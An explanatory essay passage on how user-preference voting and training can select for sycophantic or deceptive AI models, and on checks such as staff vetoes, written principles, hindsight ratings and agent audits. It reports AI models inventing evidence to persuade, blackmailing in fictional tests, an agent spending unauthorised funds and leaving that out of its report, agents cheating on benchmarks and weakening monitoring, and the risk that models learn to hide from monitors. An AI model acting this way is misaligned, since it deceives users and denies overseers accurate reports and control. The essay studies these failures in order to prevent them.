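El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, gave models the more ordinary goal of writing the message that an audience preferred. Two open models with about 8 billion weights each wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two versions of each message and each chose one. The researchers then trained each model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

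The table shows the results for text feedback. The model was tested on 1,024 products, candidates or articles it hadn't trained on, and a judge model estimated how many of its messages contained false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate against untrained model | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
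| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in Qwen's misleading social media posts. That increase is convincing because the number of misleading posts rose from about 17 to 49. The 39.6% increase in Qwen's misleading sales pitches was a rise from about nine to 13, which could easily be chance. Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more often. Across all their measures, which also included populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior, harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure. The evidence is therefore stronger for a general tendency than for any single figure.

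The researchers did one check with people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the 55.9% in the simulation, so the simulated audience was a good guide to what people liked in that task. The check didn't test whether people preferred the pitches because of the false claims.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment that directly examined the connection between dishonesty and reward. Models acted as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court, using a fixed list of evidence. Another AI model played the juror, and the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's belief that the defendant was guilty. With an initially skeptical juror, 100 steps of training raised the smaller model's average reward from this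 increase from 0.49 to 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per case to more than six. The models also invented more when selling houses and giving nutrition advice, tasks on which they hadn't trained.

Wei and colleagues then analyzed 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the case, the prompt and the model. The tactics most strongly associated with success included misrepresenting evidence, pressing the juror to change their mind and inventing facts, as well as some honest ones, such as logical argument. The covariance account predicts this, because training on the juror's belief will strengthen whatever tactics go with persuasion, honest or not.

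The models didn't always recognize that claims they had made up were false. Later checkpoints were worse at recognizing false claims, even outside the role of prosecutor. Some of the added dishonesty was therefore closer to carelessness than to deliberate deception, and asking the model whether its claims were true wouldn't reliably expose it. The juror was also the model that checked the conversations for misconduct, so anything it consistently missed could have affected both the reward and the measurement of misconduct.

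Training doesn't always have this effect. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that 50 steps of reinforcement learning toward a business goal changed the rate of deception by only two percentage points, well within the noise. The courtroom experiment used twice as many steps and different tasks and rewards, so the two results don't contradict each other. But a developer can't assume that every reward based on pleasing or persuading people will quickly make a model lie.

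### Do models change what raters want?

In all these calculations, raters' tastes stay the same while the model changes. But people who use a chatbot every day may come to expect its style, and then rate the next version higher for having more of it. If so, companies would be selecting models by a standard that earlier models had helped set.

Researchers have measured some parts of this loop. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people more willing to use it again. The campaign to keep GPT-4o showed that some users become attached to one model's personality. In both cases people came to favor a particular model, but neither shows that they acquired a lasting taste for flattery that they would apply to other models.

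In a simulation, Williams and colleagues trained a model to advise users who were considering something harmful. It learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead, enjoyed the experience and gave better ratings afterward. The model had raised its ratings by changing what its users did. However, the researchers had designed the simulated users to react this way, and they describe this setup as unrealistic.

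The remaining step, in which users of one version judge later versions by a changed standard, is conjecture. Their standard could also change in the opposite direction. Many people laughed at the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, and users who have learned to spot empty praise may start to rate it lower.

Whether users grow fonder of agreement or tire of it makes a large difference over several releases. In the earlier example, the lab picks the most popular of ten versions each round, and the correlation between popularity and agreeableness is 0.3. If that correlation stays constant, five rounds make the model 2.3 standard deviations more agreeable. If users grow fonder of agreement and the correlation rises by 0.05 a round, the shift is 3.1 standard deviations. If they tire of agreement and the correlation falls by 0.1 a round, the shift peaks at about 0.9 standard deviations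 and has begun to reverse by the fifth release.

A company could test whether a model version changes its users' taste by giving randomly chosen groups different versions for several months, then asking everyone to judge the same pairs of answers with the models' names hidden. If people who had used the more flattering version chose flattering answers more often, that version would have changed their taste. The company would also have to follow up with people who had stopped using the product, because the vote can shift when users who dislike a version leave, even if nobody's taste has changed.

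## What can check or correct the vote?

Adjusting for style removes the reward for length and formatting, gold questions catch careless raters, and strategyproof rules discourage lying. But careful, honest raters can still prefer a version that is bad for them, and correcting that requires information from outside the vote.

### Letting staff overrule users

The simplest correction is a veto. In May 2025, after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed its launch rules so that staff could block a release for hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality. They could do so based on imperfect measurements or testers' impressions, even if an A/B test looked good. OpenAI also began adding a sycophancy test to its launch process and planned to let volunteers try some versions before release.

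A veto can stop selection from favoring a harmful trait, though the winning version will be somewhat less popular. In the earlier example, the most popular of ten versions was on average 0.46 standard deviations more agreeable than the mean. If staff first reject the three most agreeable versions and users choose among the other seven, the winner will be about 0.24 standard deviations less agreeable than the mean. The winner's popularity falls from 1.54 standard deviations above the mean to about 1.2.

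That assumes staff can measure agreeableness exactly. If their test correlates with the real trait at only 0.5, the winner will still be about 0.13 standard deviations above the mean in agreeableness.

Relying on testers' impressions also means blocking some good versions. Suppose one candidate in ten has a serious fault, and testers flag 80% of the faulty candidates and 10% of the others. They will flag 17 of every 100 candidates, and nine of those will have no serious fault. OpenAI's testers were right about the April 2025 update, but one correct warning doesn't show how often such warnings are false.

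In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the model was less lazy than its predecessor but more deceptive in internal tests, and it didn't always disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it also fell short in staying within what users had authorized.

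This is good evidence that the veto is real. As of May 2025, OpenAI had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and 16 months later a model's deception helped stop a major launch. It is weaker evidence that the veto would hold in the harder case, when users have already tried a version and like it. News reports of the cancellation don't mention a user test. A model that lies about its actions is also easier to reject than one that is slightly too flattering, because few people would defend the lying.

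The cancellation came at a bad time for OpenAI. It was just before the company's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched a competing model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI didn't lose all its work, since it planned to train the underlying model further for later versions.

Staff also need time to find a reason for a veto. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company and argued in October 2026 that it rushed from launch to launch without enough time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. And a company can set a standard too low to matter, as xAI did with its limit on dishonesty for Grok 4.1.

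### Written principles

To veto a version for bad behavior, staff need a standard of good behavior that doesn't come from the vote. OpenAI's Model Spec is meant to provide one. It already explicitly discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025. A written rule does little unless someone trains the model to follow it and checks that it does.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version has five main values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

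In the revision, OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed guidance on style and left more of it to users' preferences, on the grounds that the right style depends on a person's language, culture and tastes, and that their feedback is evidence of those tastes. But it kept a firmer rule about objectivity. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a user can explicitly ask for an answer from a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't assume they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it.

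This division is sensible because it lets users' reactions determine how long an answer is, but not whether it is true. It will be hard to apply in training, since the same thumbs-up can reward both brevity and agreement. OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully reflect the Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi objects that the five values often conflict and that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Grok 4.1's unfounded reassurance to the user who missed their cat is a difficult case because listing both honesty and care as values doesn't settle whether the model should have offered it. thezvi also criticizes OpenAI for removing instructions to love humanity and be curious as though they were matters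 of style. Someone has to decide what counts as style before leaving it to users, and that decision can be controversial.

Principles that state what an answer must not do may be easier to write down than principles that state what makes it good. Quan Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that developers should ask people what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better. Which answer is better depends on who is asking and why, so no finite set of comparisons can fully capture it, and a model may learn a substitute, such as agreeing with the user. Errors are easier to identify one at a time; for example, a citation is either real or invented. Each new prohibition also rules out more answers without readmitting any that earlier ones excluded.

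The argument works well for invented citations but less well for flattery, because flattery is a matter of degree. Prohibitions can also conflict. For example, one rule may forbid withholding medical information while another forbids helping someone harm themselves. A model that refuses every request would break very few prohibitions. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone still require positive preferences. The paper contains no new experiments.

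### Training on reasons

Anthropic has tested whether written principles can change a model's behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional situations in which a model could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. The researchers then gave it extra training on different sets of examples:

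| Extra training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of a model resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave ethical reasons | 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 1% |
| Ethical advice to users, revised against Anthropic's principles | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final revision | 19% |

For the second row, an AI judge had removed any example in which the model gave in to temptation. The researchers also tried selecting examples with the preference model they used for RLHF, but the result was worse than 15%. They think the preference model judged appropriate behavior in such situations poorly. A model that predicts which chat answers people like may not be a good guide to how an agent should act when it could blackmail someone.

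The advice examples are more interesting because they were so unlike the test. A user faced the dilemma, and the model only gave advice. Claude wrote each response, then revised it to fit the relevant section of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This set was about one twenty-eighth the size of the larger set with reasons but reduced misbehavior just as much. The revision clearly mattered, but it gave Claude both a second attempt and a written standard, and the comparison in the table doesn't separate their effects.

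In these experiments, training on situations like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. If a company trains on the sycophancy test it uses for launch decisions, a good score may no longer be a reason to release the model.

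Kutasov and colleagues showed that a little extra training can improve behavior that a developer's preference data barely covers, though someone still has to write the principles. They studied blackmail and sabotage, so their results don't show that the same training would reduce flattery.

### Who chooses the principles?

At present, the companies decide how their models should behave. OpenAI writes the Model Spec. Developers can direct a model within the limits the Spec sets, and users can direct it within the limits set by the Spec and the developer. Anthropic treats its constitution as the "final authority" on how it wants Claude to behave, according to *Claude's new constitution*.

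OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world on how the company's models should behave. Most of their views matched the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on model behavior, and OpenAI changed the Spec in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives public influence as a reason for having a public document, saying that more people should be able to understand AI and help shape it.

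A survey about principles also counts preferences, so it has the same problems with representation and disagreement. In a survey of 1,000 people, a group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute about ten respondents. The public's role was also only advisory, because OpenAI decided which disagreements should lead to changes.

Asking people about principles still has an advantage over asking them to rate answers. Someone deciding whether a chatbot should tell people they are wrong isn't being flattered at that moment, so flattery may affect their opinion less than it affects their vote on an answer about their own quarrel. But people can endorse a general value without applying it, as PRISM's participants may have done when they said they valued factuality.

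### Rating advice after seeing the result

Some votes are mistaken because people cast them too early. A customer may like a shopping assistant's advice until the television they bought arrives without the feature they needed. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether delaying the rating would help.

In the main task, a chatbot could see the details of three products and the customer couldn't. Training on ratings given at the end of the conversation taught the chatbot to claim that products had features they lacked. In the alternative, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a model simulated the customer's decision and its outcome before the rating. The outcome depended on the real product, so even if a false claim won a sale, it couldn't make the customer happy with the purchase.

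Another AI model played the customers during training. The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 real people, 100 for each. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
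| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 if the participant bought a product that failed the requirement and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price they paid.

The first ratings are almost identical. An A/B test would need about 6,200 ratings of each chatbot to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 points. If that difference were real, the chatbot whose advice people usually regretted would win. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail to show a large difference in usefulness, at least when the customer can't check what the chatbot says.

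The method is less promising for personal advice. A shopper soon learns whether a television has the right resolution, but someone who never apologizes to a friend may never find out that an apology would have saved the friendship. Even in the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything got no new information, so they would have had no reason to criticize a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good purchase. Training only on shopping also had little effect on the score in a separate test of sycophancy, which fell from 68.5% for the original model to 66.7% (lower is better).

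Simulation adds computing costs and may predict the outcome incorrectly. A company could instead ask real users again after a week or a month, but that would delay releases, and users who reply may differ from those who don't. Cursor's measure of how much code users keep avoids this difference because it doesn't require anyone to reply.

### Experts and help with checking facts

When most raters miss an error, collecting more votes makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose again that 80% of raters don't notice a wrong dose in a fluent answer, and therefore prefer it. The majority of a thousand such raters will almost certainly choose it. Three pharmacists who each have a 90% chance of noticing the error, independently of one another, will choose correctly by majority 97% of the time.

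Experts cost much more per hour, but a company needs them only where specialist knowledge matters. Three pharmacists are enough to check whether a model's answer gives the right dose, though they can't tell the company whether patients in general will find its tone too cold.

A cheaper option is to help ordinary raters check facts. Raters could use a search engine, or a second model could list an answer's claims and point out possible mistakes. Liang and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Saunders and colleagues on using model-written critiques to assist human evaluators. Such help could give crowdworkers the knowledge they lacked in *Style Over Substance*.

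The assistant can introduce errors, especially if it comes from the same family as the model under test and has learned the same falsehoods. A company can measure the assistant's value by planting errors in some answers and giving the assistant to half the raters. If those raters catch more of the planted errors and don't reject more correct answers, the assistant is probably worth its cost.

### Why agents need a different kind of check

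A person who reads a chatbot's answer sees everything the user received. But an agent may take hundreds of actions before it writes a short report, and the person judging its work often reads only that report and looks over the finished product.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* gives an example of what a final report can hide. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model needed test currency to run some software on a practice network. It couldn't get any from the usual free sources, so it searched accounts whose recovery phrases were public, found one with enough funds and spent them. The currency had no monetary value, but the model didn't have permission to use it, and its report left out where the currency came from. OpenAI discovered this three months later. Someone comparing that report with an honest one would probably have thought that both jobs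 had succeeded.

Checking a few steps at random isn't much better. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps per job, and each step has a 0.1% chance of being an unauthorized action. About 18% of jobs will contain at least one. If a job contains exactly one, a reviewer who reads ten of the 200 steps has only a 5% chance of finding it.

In October 2026 Arena began ranking models on how they behave during users' tasks. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Arena's new alignment index covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested, attributes statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Arena argues that fixed tests stop working once models detect that they are being tested. Several OpenAI models did well in the preliminary ranking, and Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth.

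That order differs from the results of CheatBench, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's test of how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, such as finding a hidden answer key. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate of cheating, 11%, and the next lowest was 39%. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 75% and Grok 78%. Both rankings can be right, because a model that avoids shortcuts may still attribute a quotation to the wrong person. But the choice of ranking could change which version a company picks, so the company needs to look at the separate behaviors as well as the total.

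Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, said that telling a model to do its own work can sometimes reduce cheating. Mazeika also warned that training models under monitoring may inadvertently teach them to hide what they do from the monitor. A developer should therefore keep some checks out of training, as with Anthropic's dilemmas.

Serious misconduct in ordinary use seems much rarer than cheating on CheatBench. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found that agents severely oversold their work, making it look more successful than it was, in 1.8% of real coding sessions, and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. According to the post, these figures shouldn't be used to compare models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

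Randomly assigning users to versions would solve that problem, but a company would need many sessions. Detecting a doubling from 1.8% to 3.6% takes about 1,300 sessions with each version, and detecting an increase of a fifth takes about 23,500. Someone, or more likely another model, has to examine each session's full record. That costs far more than counting clicks, and it raises privacy questions when the records contain customers' code.

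### The case for keeping the vote

Fixed tests measure only the faults their designers thought of. OpenAI found that live use helps it spot subtle problems, such as changes in tone, and learn what matters most to people. In April 2025, feedback after a release helped expose sycophancy that OpenAI's offline tests had missed.

The A/B test had also used feedback from users, but it gave the opposite result. One likely reason is that complaints include explanations, which a win rate lacks. A company can therefore learn more from users by reading their objections as well as counting their votes. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so it could use those clicks to find conversations to investigate, without training the model to get more thumbs-up. Staff would still have to recognize when the model was right and the user disliked the answer.

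Votes also give users some influence over a product whose rules they didn't write. A developer that consulted only its own staff could easily miss the gap that Zhang and colleagues found between models' answers and what people wanted. On questions of taste, such as how warm or brief an answer should be, nobody is a better judge than the person who will read it.

Experts have biases too. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who have internalized the Model Spec, which makes them good at noticing departures from it. If the Spec is wrong about what people need, they are poorly placed to notice, and the first sign of the problem may be a user's complaint.
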